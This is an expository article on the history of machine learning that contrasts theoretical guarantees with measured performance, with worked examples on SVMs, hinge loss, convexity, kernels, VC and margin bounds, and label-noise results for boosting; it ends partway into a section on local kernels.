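# Proofs and experiments in the history of machine learning, from support vector machines to deep learning

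## Background: learning from examples and two ways to justify a method

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that improve at a task by adjusting to examples. To make a program that transcribes speech, a programmer collects many recordings with their transcripts, then runs a procedure that tunes the program until its output matches the transcripts. Researchers have devised many such procedures and have argued for decades about how to choose among them. From the mid-1990s to about 2012, much of the field preferred methods that came with proofs, above all the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes of examples with the widest possible margin. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had no comparable proofs, but it later did so much better on measured tasks that most of the field adopted it. Researchers came to treat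 results on public test data as the main evidence for a method.

### Training and testing a classifier

One learning task is to tell a handwritten 3 from a handwritten 7. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the computer receives 784 numbers. People have already recorded which digit each of about 12,000 images shows. An image together with its correct answer is called an example, and the answer is called the label, written as +1 for a 3 and −1 for a 7. A classifier is a function that turns the 784 numbers into one of the two labels.

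A linear classifier is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs "3" if the total is positive and "7" otherwise. Each image can be thought of as a point in a 784-dimensional space, which the classifier cuts in two with a flat surface. The classifier has 785 parameters, the weights and the constant, and training means finding good values for them.

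That requires a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the predictions are. Counting mistakes works badly in training because a slight change to one weight usually alters no prediction, so the count stays the same and can't be used to tell which way to adjust the weight. Finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes is also NP-hard, as Hardt and Recht note in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021). This means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large instance, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

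Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, an easier formula that stands in for the count. A common one is the hinge loss. If y is the label and s is the classifier's total for an image, the loss on that image is

max(1 − ys, 0).

A 3 with a total of 2 has a hinge loss of 0. A 3 with a total of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6 even though the prediction is right, because the total is too close to the boundary, and a 3 with a total of −1 has a loss of 2. Theorists can sometimes connect a low hinge loss to a low number of mistakes, but in general, according to Hardt and Recht, people use surrogate losses as a rule of thumb and find out by trial and error how well they work.

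Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to reduce the loss. The program picks a few images, computes how the loss on them would change if each parameter rose slightly, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, if a 3 lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it, the program adds a small multiple of the image to the weights. For a 7 in the same situation, it subtracts the multiple instead. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged.

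Low loss on the training images is weak evidence that a classifier will work on new ones, since a program that merely stored the training images and their labels would score perfectly. Researchers therefore keep some labelled images back, about two thousand in this case, and count the errors on those after training. A linear classifier gets about 97 per cent of these held-out 3s and 7s right. This is only slightly better than the 95 per cent from a simpler method, which averages the training 3s and the training 7s separately and labels each new image by whichever average it resembles more.

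Performing well on examples that played no part in training is what researchers mean by generalisation. Hardt and Recht write it as an identity, here in words:

loss on all images = loss on training images + (loss on all images − loss on training images).

This is trivial algebra, but it is useful because it separates the training loss, which the programmer can compute and reduce, from the difference in brackets, which nobody can compute exactly. A researcher can estimate this difference, called the generalisation gap, from held-out data or try to prove that it must be small. Both approaches assume that future images come from the same source as the old ones. A classifier trained on American handwriting may do badly on European 7s, which often have a bar through the stem, and a researcher could not have foreseen this from a good test score or a theorem about American handwriting.

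### Convex and non-convex losses

Much of the dispute between supporters of SVMs and supporters of neural networks concerned the shape of the loss. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, and its total loss is (w − 1)². The graph of the loss against w is a bowl with its lowest point at w = 1. This curve is convex, which means a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it.

Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum. Suppose a convex curve had a local minimum and a lower point elsewhere. The straight line from the minimum to the lower point would slope downwards from the start. A convex curve never rises above the line between two of its points, so the curve would also have to fall right beside the minimum, which is impossible. A program that keeps taking suitably small steps downhill will therefore approach the lowest possible loss from any starting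 point.

The loss w⁴ − 4w² + w + 6 has two valleys with a hump between them, one near w = −1.47, where the loss is about 0.56, and the other near w = 1.35, where it is about 3.38. A program that starts at w = −2 and goes downhill in small steps ends up in the lower valley. If it starts at w = 2, it ends up in the higher one, with a loss about six times as high, and the slope nearby doesn't show that a lower valley exists.

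The hinge loss of a linear classifier is convex in all 785 parameters together, so, like a bowl, it has no local minimum above its lowest point. But this guarantee applies only to the training loss, and even the best linear boundary may still tell digits apart poorly.

### Neural networks

A neural network alternates linear steps with simple non-linear operations. For the two digits, a small network might compute 30 different weighted sums of the pixels, replace every negative result with zero, and then take a weighted sum of those 30 numbers. This network has 23,581 parameters, compared with 785 for the linear classifier. If it didn't replace negatives with zero, the two linear steps would be equivalent to one. The 30 intermediate numbers describe the image, and training adjusts this description as well as the final decision, which is called feature learning. In a deep network, each layer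 computes new features from those of the layer before.

This network's loss is no longer convex. Exchanging two of the 30 intermediate units, together with all their weights, gives a different point in parameter space but the same function, so every minimum has many equally good counterparts. If the loss were convex, the point halfway between two such minima would be at least as good as they are. But at that point the two exchanged units have identical weights, so the network effectively has one unit fewer, which usually makes the loss higher.

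Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter of a network. It applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, from the output backward, reusing the results from later layers. Computing all 23,581 slopes takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. The slopes give the direction of each step but don't guarantee where the steps will end.

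A convolutional network is a neural network designed for images. It slides one small grid of weights, perhaps five by five, across the whole picture, so a detector for horizontal strokes works wherever the stroke is. This takes fewer parameters than giving each unit its own weight for every pixel, because every position uses the same 25 weights and a constant. On the held-out 3s and 7s, the small network with 30 units gets about 98 per cent right, and a convolutional network with 18 layers gets more than 99.

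### From the perceptron to large models

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a linear classifier that corrected its weights after each mistake. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised it in 1969 because it could not separate classes that no flat surface divides. Networks with several layers can separate such classes, and interest in them revived after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation in 1986. Interest faded again in the 1990s, which the survey *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017) attributes to the difficulty of training many layers and to competition from SVMs, which Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues introduced between 1992 and 1995. Jürgen Schmidhuber writes in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that SVMs and other non-neural methods dominated many practical applications around 2000,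 though networks still won in certain domains. SVMs belong to the kernel methods, a leading family of non-neural methods that compare examples by a fixed measure of similarity and learn only how to weight the comparisons. In 2006 Hinton revived work on deep networks with a way of preparing them on unlabelled data before the main training, and in 2012 a deep network won ImageNet, an annual contest in image recognition. Many people date the shift to deep learning from that victory. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) dates it to between 2009 and 2012, because speech researchers had already begun to turn to deep networks. Today's large models, which write text and computer code, are deep networks with far more parameters, and their developers still train them with variants of SGD.

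On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with one of these models, Anthropic's Claude, and computer checks confirmed it within a day (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). According to an evaluation by the non-profit METR, progress remains exponential on some tasks, but models are weaker on tasks that call for judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

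### Proof and measurement

Anyone who proposes a new method has to give other people a reason to use it, which can be a theorem or a measurement, such as the 97 per cent on held-out digits. According to Zachary Lipton's *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (KDnuggets, 2015), the typical theorem guarantees that, given enough time, the algorithm will find a classifier no worse than the best one in some class, or worse by only a limited amount.

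A method with a guarantee can be less useful than one without, and Lipton, then a doctoral student, gave several explanations. Even the best classifier in the class may be bad. A spell-checker can be guaranteed to catch certain misspellings, but a human editor, who comes with no guarantee, is far more useful to a writer. Guarantees also tend to cover the worst case, which may never occur in real data. Some rest on assumptions that everyone knows to be false. For example, many theorems about one popular method for sorting documents by topic assume that the choice of each word depends on a randomly chosen topic and not on the words around it. Lipton did not conclude that theory was useless. He conceded in the article that the most valuable algorithms of all may well be old and well-understood ones such as linear regression.

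Measuring accuracy also relies on theory. With about two thousand held-out images, the 97 per cent has a margin of error of roughly three-quarters of a percentage point either way, calculated using a statistical result that assumes the images are independent of one another. In a blog post, *The State of Tight Bounds*, the machine learning researcher John Langford wrote that bounds computed from held-out data are the best available for judging how well a predictor will do in future, but are little help in explaining why learning works or designing a better algorithm. Bounds computed from the training data alone are more useful for those two purposes and less useful for judging future performance. Both kinds of bound assume independence, which Langford thought was often implausible for natural problems.

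Langford also sorted researchers by the way they work, in *Research Styles in Machine Learning*. People in the engineering style attack a particular problem however they can, then describe what they did. Those in the scientific style look for principles and test a technique on many different problems. Those in the mathematical style prove theorems that bear on learning, often without implementing or testing an algorithm. Langford thought all three styles useful, noted that many people move between them, and regretted that some failed to appreciate work in the other styles. Another post on the same blog, *How should we, as researchers in machine learning, organize ourselves?*, complained more sharply that the simplest way to get a paper past reviewers was to show theoretical progress on a standard problem, even though it was very unclear that the mathematical model fitted any real problem.

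Machine learning research often mixes proofs and experiments. Rosenblatt noticed in experiments that if a linear function could classify a set of images perfectly, the perceptron would make only a limited number of mistakes before it classified them all correctly. Hardt and Recht report that a proof soon followed. Later, SVM researchers published test errors, and neural network researchers proved theorems about which functions a network can represent.

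Researchers disagree about how to choose a method when the evidence conflicts. Suppose one method has a convex loss and a proved limit on its error, and another has neither but makes fewer mistakes on the held-out images. Someone who takes a theory-driven approach, choosing methods mainly by what can be proved about them, will suspect that the second method's better score comes from luck, tuning to that particular test, or a quirk of the data that the next application won't share. Someone who takes an empirical approach goes mainly by measured performance, and so will choose the second method and leave the missing proof to theorists.

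## What was proved in favour of convex learning

Supporters of SVMs could cite theorems about training, errors on new examples, and the loss used in place of the error count. These theorems rest on different assumptions, and only the ones about training require convexity.

### From counting errors to the hinge loss

If f(x) is the classifier's total on an example x and y is the label, then y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The error count is 1 for a negative product and 0 for a positive one, whereas the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). The table compares the two at three values of the product, along with two other surrogates that Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) analysed in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. One is the exponential loss of AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers. The other is a sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(y·f(x)),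 which is not convex because its graph flattens out at both ends.

| y·f(x) | Error count | Hinge loss | Exponential loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 2.72 | 1.76 |

Each of the three surrogates is always at least as large as the error count, so a low total on any of them guarantees few training errors.

In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) got from the error count to the hinge loss by changing one exponent. They gave each training example a slack ξ, the amount by which y·f(x) falls short of 1, and considered minimising the sum of ξ^σ. If σ is tiny, every positive slack contributes about 1 (at σ = 0.01, slacks of 0.5 and 2 contribute 0.993 and 1.007), so the sum is nearly a count of the examples that fall short. Minimising that count is in general NP-complete. They therefore set σ = 1, the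 smallest value at which their problem has a unique solution, which can be found efficiently. The sum is then the total hinge loss.

### The widest margin

If one flat boundary separates the training examples, many others usually do too. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, chose the boundary that lies farthest from the nearest examples. Their classifier is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is the constant. Rescaling w and b doesn't move the boundary, so one can choose the scale at which the nearest examples on each side have y·f(x) = 1. The empty strip between the classes is then 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. Finding the widest strip therefore means finding the shortest w:

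minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input is one-dimensional, with a positive example at x = 1 and a negative one at x = 2. The solution is w = −2 and b = 3, so f(1) = 1 and f(2) = −1. The boundary lies halfway, at x = 1.5, and the strip has width 2/|w| = 1, which is the full distance between the two examples.

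Real classes overlap, and then no w meets all the conditions. The usual remedy is to allow slack at a price:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)).

The user picks C. A large C penalises errors heavily, and a small one favours a wide strip even if some examples fall inside it or on the wrong side. Both terms are convex in w and b, so their sum is convex.

### The dual problem and the kernel trick

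The same solution comes out of a second problem, the dual, which has one unknown αᵢ for each training example instead of one weight for each input:

maximise Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

The weights are then w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. In the two-point example the last condition makes the two unknowns equal, and the objective becomes 2α − α²/2. This peaks at α = 2 (if C is at least 2), which gives w = 2·1 − 2·2 = −2, as before.

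Correctly classified examples outside the strip get αᵢ = 0. Deleting them and retraining would give the same boundary. The remaining examples are the support vectors, which give the method its name.

The inputs enter the dual only through the dot products xᵢ·xⱼ. Boser and colleagues exploited this with an idea from the 1960s, now known as the kernel trick. Suppose a researcher wants to replace each input x = (x₁, x₂) with the three features (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²), so that a flat boundary among the features becomes a curved one among the inputs. The dot product of the feature vectors for x and z equals (x·z)². For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), multiplying the feature vectors gives 9 + 12 + 4 = 25, and squaring x·z gives 5² = 25. The program can therefore use K(x, z) = (x·z)² in place of each dot product in the dual, without computing the features.

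The saving is large for images. Raising the product to the fourth power on pictures of 16 by 16 pixels corresponds to using 183,181,376 features, by Burges's count. The Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), where the user sets the width σ, corresponds to infinitely many, yet training with it takes roughly as long as training without a kernel. A valid kernel has to satisfy Mercer's condition, which ensures that K is a product of feature vectors in some space. If a kernel fails the condition, the dual may have no solution. An early kernel, tanh(κx·z − δ), turns the SVM into a neural network with a single hidden layer and one hidden unit for each support vector. Burges notes that this kernel meets Mercer's condition only for some values of κ and δ.

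### Two senses of "convex loss"

The hinge loss is convex as a function of the output f(x). Developers of deep networks usually train classifiers with the cross-entropy, which for two classes is ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) and is also convex in the output. But training changes the parameters, so optimisation depends on the shape of the loss as a function of the parameters.

A loss that is convex in the output f(x) is also convex in the parameters if f is linear in them, the condition that Bartlett and colleagues state. An SVM meets this condition because w·x + b is linear in w and b, and it still does when a kernel replaces x with a fixed set of features. A network with a hidden layer does not, because it multiplies parameters together. The simplest example is f(x) = abx, with weights a and b. For a single training example with x = 1 and y = 1, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − ab). This loss is 0 at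 a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but 1 at the midpoint, a = b = 0. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so the loss is not convex in a and b. Both slopes are also zero at the midpoint, so gradient descent started there would not move, even though the loss is lower on either side.

Training a network's last layer is a convex problem if the earlier layers are fixed. Cortes and Vapnik recall that Rosenblatt had no way to train all the layers of a perceptron, so he fixed the earlier ones and adjusted only the last. An SVM has the same structure, with a kernel in place of the fixed layers, and its training problem is convex because it doesn't learn features.

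### The guarantee about training

For an SVM with a valid kernel, every local minimum of the training objective is global. Boser and colleagues considered this, and the uniqueness of the solution under a mild condition, an important advantage over methods whose result depends on where training starts. Burges proved that if several solutions tie, every point on the straight line between any two of them is also a solution. A user can also check whether a solution is optimal, because the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities linking the αᵢ to the constraints, hold at an optimum of a convex problem of this kind and nowhere else. People who trained neural networks in the 1990s had no comparable way to check whether better weights existed.

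The problem can also be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Boser and colleagues cited the ellipsoid method as proof, but added that algorithms without this guarantee were faster in practice. Guyon, Boser and Vapnik reported in *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-dimension Classifiers* that, in theory, computing time grew as the number of support vectors raised to a power below ten, but in their experiments the power was about two.

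The guarantee covers the training objective for a fixed kernel and C, but not the choice of either, which people generally made by trying several values on held-out examples. Burges called the kernel "a very big rug under which to sweep parameters". The guarantee also didn't make SVMs easy to use. With 60,000 examples the dual involves 3.6 billion products, so programs had to work through the data in pieces. Campbell and Cristianini, in *Simple Learning Algorithms for Training Support Vector Machines*, thought this kind of difficulty had kept SVMs from becoming a standard tool, whereas neural networks had spread within a few years of their introduction. Their own method made small repeated corrections and was about as simple to program as the perceptron, but it still converged to the optimum.

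### The VC bound

Finding the lowest training loss does not help if the classifier fails on new examples. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved the main theorem about this, which bounds the gap between training error and error on new examples in terms of how flexible the classifier is.

Their measure of flexibility starts from a set of functions, such as all the straight lines that divide a plane in two. The set shatters a group of points if, for every way of labelling the points, at least one function in the set gets every label right. Straight lines can shatter three points that don't lie in a row, because some line fits each of the eight labellings, but they can't shatter any four points in the plane. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the set can shatter, so it is 3 for lines in the plane. For linear classifiers with n inputs it is n + 1, or 785 for images of 28 by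 28 pixels.

Here the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, but the two can differ. Burges describes the family of classifiers sign(sin(ax)), which has one parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension.

With l training examples, VC dimension h and a chosen probability of failure η, the bound as Burges gives it is

error on new examples ≤ training error + √[(h(ln(2l/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / l],

and it holds with probability at least 1 − η. Take l = 60,000, h = 785 and η = 0.05. Then 2l/h is 152.9, and its logarithm is 5.03. Adding 1 and multiplying by 785 gives about 4,733. The term for η adds 4.4. Dividing the sum by 60,000 gives 0.079, and the square root of that is 0.281.

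The theorem thus allows a linear classifier trained on 60,000 images to do up to 28 percentage points worse on new images than on its training images. For the earlier example, with roughly 12,000 images of 3s and 7s, the formula gives 54 points, while the measured error on held-out images was about 3 per cent. Getting the formula down to 5 points would take about 3.1 million examples. Other versions of the theorem have different constants.

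The theorem assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same source, that the VC dimension is finite, and that the researcher chose the set of functions before looking at the data. It assumes nothing about the source itself. This makes the theorem attractive, but it is also one reason the bounds are so loose, because they have to hold for the worst source and the worst function in the set. Burges illustrates the worst case with a "notebook classifier", which records the labels of the first m training examples and gives every later example the same label. If the notebook has room for the whole training set and the two classes are equally common, the classifier makes no training errors but gets half of all new examples wrong. Any bound that depends only on VC dimension and training error has to hold for classifiers like this one.

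Vapnik's practical proposal, structural risk minimisation, was to arrange classifiers in nested sets of increasing VC dimension, train one from each set, and keep the one with the lowest sum of training error and square-root term. Burges called this a principled way to choose a method, but admitted that criticism would be fair if the bound wasn't tight for any of the candidates, in which case "we must rely on experiment to be the judge".

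As the VC dimension h grows, the square-root term eventually passes 1 and the bound becomes vacuous. With 60,000 examples, this happens when h is about 22,400. Eric Baum and David Haussler showed in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer of on-off units can have a VC dimension about as large as its number of weights. The small network for 3s and 7s, with 30 hidden units, has 23,581 parameters, and using that number as h gives a gap of 102 percentage points. Networks with millions of parameters are far beyond the range where the formula is useful.

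So are most of the SVMs that people wanted to use. With the fourth-power kernel on 16 by 16 images, the VC dimension is one more than the number of features, or about 183 million. With the Gaussian kernel it can be infinite, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Burges called it "a striking conundrum" that these classifiers nevertheless worked so well. He also pointed out that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example, often performs well despite having infinite VC dimension and no training errors.

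### Why margins seemed to rescue the argument

The proposed explanation was that an SVM doesn't use the full flexibility of its feature space, because it looks only for boundaries with a wide margin. Wide strips are harder to fit between points than thin lines. Burges worked this out for a close relative of the SVM, which he called a gap tolerant classifier. It makes predictions only for points that lie inside a certain ball and outside the strip, and any other point counts as correct. If the ball has diameter at most D, the strip has width at least M, and there are d features, the VC dimension is at most

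min(D²/M², d) + 1,

with D²/M² rounded up to a whole number. The number of features can be as large as one likes. If the ball is ten times as wide as the strip, the VC dimension is at most 101, and with 60,000 examples the gap falls to 12 points, even in a space of a billion dimensions. A similar ratio had appeared in the 1960s in the limit on the perceptron's mistakes.

Turning this into a theorem about SVMs proved awkward. The VC bound requires a set of functions chosen in advance, but nobody knows how wide the margin will be until the SVM has seen the data. Burges reported that the original argument was known to be flawed for this reason, and added a second objection of his own, about how to treat new examples that fall inside the strip. John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues found a valid way to let the set depend on the data, at the price of much looser bounds. Campbell and Cristianini quote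 one of these. If a linear classifier gets all m training examples right, then with probability 1 − δ its error on new examples is at most

(1/m)[k log(8em/k) log(32m) + log(8m/δ)], where k = 577R²/γ², rounded down.

R is the radius of a ball around the data, and γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. As hoped, the dimension of the space doesn't appear in the bound, but the constant 577 makes the bound very loose. The widest possible margin is γ = R, which gives k = 577. Even in this most favourable case, the bound is vacuous with 60,000 examples, because the limit on the error is 107 per cent using natural logarithms and higher using logarithms to base 2.

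Limits on the error averaged over all the training sets one might have drawn looked much better. Vapnik proved that for separable data and boundaries through the origin, this average error is at most the average of D²/M², divided by the number of examples. With D²/M² = 100 and 60,000 examples, that is 0.17 per cent. Another limit comes from leaving out each training example in turn, training on the rest, and testing on the one left out. If that example wasn't a support vector, the boundary stays where it was and the prediction is right. At worst, every support vector is misclassified when left out, so the average error is at most the average proportion of support vectors in the training set.

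Cortes and Vapnik compared the proportion of support vectors with measured errors on 60,000 handwritten digits, using one classifier for each digit. Support vectors made up between 1.6 and 4.6 per cent of the examples, and the classifiers' test errors ranged from 0.14 to 0.63 per cent. This is a far more useful limit than 28 points. However, the theorem concerns averages over training sets, and Cortes and Vapnik used the counts from only one. Burges had a more practical complaint. He wrote "I have yet to find a use for this bound", because in many situations the error went up while the number of support vectors went down.

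Burges then tested whether a loose bound could still help someone choose a classifier. He trained SVMs with Gaussian kernels of different widths on 10,000 digit images and measured their errors on 60,000 others. The bound based on D²/M² was about a hundred times the measured error, but in the case he plotted, both were lowest at the same kernel width. For the digits 2 to 9, the square of the width that minimised the bound was within a factor of two of the best value. For the digit 1, the result was inconclusive. The support-vector limit was tighter but had no minimum in the range he tried, so it could not be used to choose a width. The margin theory therefore had some value as a rule of thumb for setting a parameter, but the evidence for this was an experiment on one kind of data.

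### What low surrogate loss says about errors

A separate worry was that an SVM minimises the wrong thing. A classifier with the lowest possible hinge loss might, for all anyone had shown, make more errors than necessary. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, studied how close a classifier trained on a convex surrogate can come to the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. Bartlett and colleagues simplified and extended the analysis. For each surrogate they derived a function ψ such that, for every classifier f,

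ψ(error rate of f − lowest possible error rate) ≤ average surrogate loss of f − lowest possible average.

For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so if a classifier's average hinge loss is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, its error rate is within one percentage point of the lowest possible. For the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), and the same gap of 0.01 allows an error rate up to 14 percentage points above the lowest possible.

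A single ambiguous image shows why this works for the hinge loss. Suppose that seven out of ten people who produced this image meant a 3, labelled +1, and the rest meant a 7, labelled −1. An output of +1 has a loss of 0 on each 3 and 2 on each 7, so its average loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is the minimum. An output of −1 has an average loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and an output of 0 has an average loss of 1. Every negative output therefore has an average loss at least 0.4 above the minimum. Calling the image a 7 raises the error rate by the same 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7.

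A surrogate with this property, that the wrong side always has a strictly higher expected loss, is called classification-calibrated. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. A kink at zero can stop a convex loss from being calibrated. An example is the loss that equals e^(−2u) for u = y·f(x) up to 0 and e^(−u) above 0. If an image has a 40% chance of being a 3 and a 60% chance of being a 7, the output that minimises this expected loss is 0, which puts the image on the boundary instead of on the side of the 7s.

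The theorem compares f with the best of all possible functions, using averages over the whole source of examples. If even the best linear classifier has a hinge loss well above the lowest possible, the right-hand side is large and the inequality is of little help. A rich kernel removes this problem in the long run. Steinwart (2005), in *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers*, proved that several types of SVM are universally consistent, which means that their error rate approaches the lowest possible for any source as the number of examples grows without limit. Universal consistency alone does not establish how many examples are enough. Nearest-neighbour rules had been known since 1977 to have the same property, provided the number of neighbours grows at a suitable rate.

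The calibration theorems answered an objection to SVMs by showing that replacing the error count with a convex loss need not lead to a worse classifier. But they don't favour convex losses as such. The sigmoid loss isn't convex, yet it is calibrated, with the same ψ as the hinge loss. The inequality also holds for every f, so it covers a neural network trained with the hinge loss as much as an SVM.

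### Why neural networks looked worse

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network is NP-complete even if the network has only three units. Two hidden units each switch on or off depending on a weighted sum of the inputs, and a third unit combines their outputs. The problem is to decide whether any weights make this network classify all the training examples correctly. This is easy for a single linear unit. When no perfect boundary exists, minimising the number of errors is hard even for a single unit, but SVM researchers had avoided that difficulty by using a convex loss instead. With a hidden layer, the problem remains non-convex even after that change.

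Blum and Rivest's worst-case theorem rules out a method that is fast on every training set (unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe), but it leaves open whether the training sets people care about are hard. It also assumes a network of exactly three on-off units. In practice, people can add units until a good fit becomes easy to find, and can use smooth units, whose slopes show how to adjust the weights to reduce the error.

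Bad local minima were also proved to exist. Peter Auer, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1995 that even a single unit with a smooth S-shaped output, trained on the squared error, can have a number of local minima that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A bad minimum is easy to construct for a network like the one with 30 hidden units. If the weights make all 30 sums negative for every training image, the network replaces the sums with zeros and gives every image the same output. This remains true after any small change to the weights, because the sums stay negative. If 3s and 7s are equally common and the output lies strictly between −1 and +1, the average hinge loss is exactly 1, half the images are misclassified, and no small change reduces the loss.

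Examples like this prove that training can fail, but not that it usually does. Burges wrote that "many local minima usually exist" for neural networks, without saying how much worse they were than the best one. Having many minima isn't a problem in itself, since reordering 30 hidden units can produce about 2.7 × 10³² equally good ones. It takes experiments to find out how good the minima that SGD reaches are.

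The guarantees on generalisation were not much stronger for SVMs than for neural networks. The VC bound was vacuous for networks of any useful size and for SVMs with powerful kernels, and the rigorous margin bound was no better at 60,000 examples. Burges wrote that no theory guaranteed high accuracy for a given family of SVMs on a given problem. There was, however, a plausible explanation of why SVMs generalised, based on a quantity that training explicitly controlled, and some bounds on their average error came out at a few per cent. Most importantly, SVM training was proved to find the global minimum of its objective. In 2006 Bartlett and colleagues wrote that convex methods had "largely displaced" non-convex ones such as neural networks in the machine learning literature.

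## What was proved about the limits of convex learning

Theorists began publishing results that weakened the case for convex methods well before 2006, when Bartlett and colleagues described how widely those methods had spread. Some results showed drawbacks of requiring convexity, and others removed reasons to distrust neural networks.

### Label noise and convex boosting

Boosting methods such as AdaBoost give each of a fixed set of weak classifiers a weight and label new examples by a weighted vote. Many of these methods choose the weights that minimise a convex potential, which is a smooth convex function of y·f(x) that never rises, slopes downwards at zero and approaches zero as y·f(x) grows. The exponential loss and the cross-entropy are both convex potentials.

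Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that random mistakes in the labels can make any such method no more accurate than guessing. For every convex potential and every noise rate between 0 and one half, they constructed four examples that a weighted vote can classify perfectly. If each label is then flipped with that probability, the weights that minimise the potential misclassify two of the four original examples.

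The four examples each have two inputs and the label +1. One lies at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ), and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. The weights (1, 0) classify all four correctly. When γ = 0.05 and 10 per cent of the labels are flipped, the average exponential loss is lowest at weights of about (1.27, 2.01). These weights give the two examples at (0.05, −0.05) a total of 0.05 × (1.27 − 2.01) = −0.037, so the vote labels them −1. The average loss at these weights is 0.84. The best weights that ignore the second input make no errors, but their average loss is higher, at 0.87.

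The example at (1, 0) causes the trouble. It has the wrong label one time in ten, and the loss on that wrong label grows exponentially with the first weight, so the first weight has to stay small. The other three examples then have totals close to zero. The best way to lower their combined loss is to raise the second weight, because each unit adds 0.25 to the total of the example at (γ, 5γ) and subtracts only 0.05 from each of the other two.

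Long and Servedio proved that neither stopping the training early nor setting a limit in advance on the sum of the weights' magnitudes solves the problem. They also ran an experiment with 21 yes-or-no features, 4,000 examples and 10 per cent label noise. A simple majority vote of the features classifies every example correctly before the noise is added. Across 100 such datasets, AdaBoost had an average training error of 33 per cent, and two boosting methods with gentler potentials had 30 and 27 per cent.

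One response was to give up convexity. A convex potential that slopes downwards at zero must keep rising at least as steeply on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few wrongly labelled examples far from the boundary can dominate the total. Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, used a potential that flattens out on the wrong side and reported that it did much better than AdaBoost on the Long–Servedio problem. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) added experimental evidence for a similar, earlier method of Freund's.

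In 2015 Brendan van Rooyen and colleagues kept the loss convex but let it go below zero. Their "unhinged" loss is 1 − y·f(x), and with a cap on the length of the weight vector, minimising it gives the same classifier with or without random label noise. Long and Servedio replied in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) by constructing a dataset on which that classifier gets half the examples wrong even when every label is correct. Minimising this loss amounts to comparing each new example with the average of each class, much like the simple method that got 95 per cent of the 3s and 7s right. Long and Servedio acknowledged that the unhinged loss had given reasonable accuracy on natural data. Failure on a constructed dataset is therefore poor evidence about how a method will do on real ones, and this applies to their 2010 theorem too.

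Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argued that people had blamed convex losses for a failure caused by linear classifiers. They wrote a boosting algorithm that can build several kinds of classifier with the same convex losses. On Long and Servedio's data, it failed as the theorem predicts when it built linear classifiers, but it found the best possible predictor at every noise level when it built decision trees, which split the examples into groups by a series of questions. Their proofs and small experiments assume that the training data cover every possible input, so they don't address generalisation.

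This reply is convincing about the cause, but it doesn't restore the guarantee of a global minimum, which depended on a linear classifier. SVM researchers could reply that a linear classifier with a richer set of fixed features would also handle the four examples, and a Gaussian kernel supplies such features. The theorem therefore matters most for convex methods whose features are too poor for the task. It doesn't cover the hinge loss, which has a kink, but it would cover a version with the kink rounded off.

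### How many examples a local kernel needs

With enough terms, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) objected that such theorems don't limit how many terms are needed. A table listing the right answer for every possible input can also represent any function, but nobody could store the table for 28 by 28 images or collect the examples to fill it.

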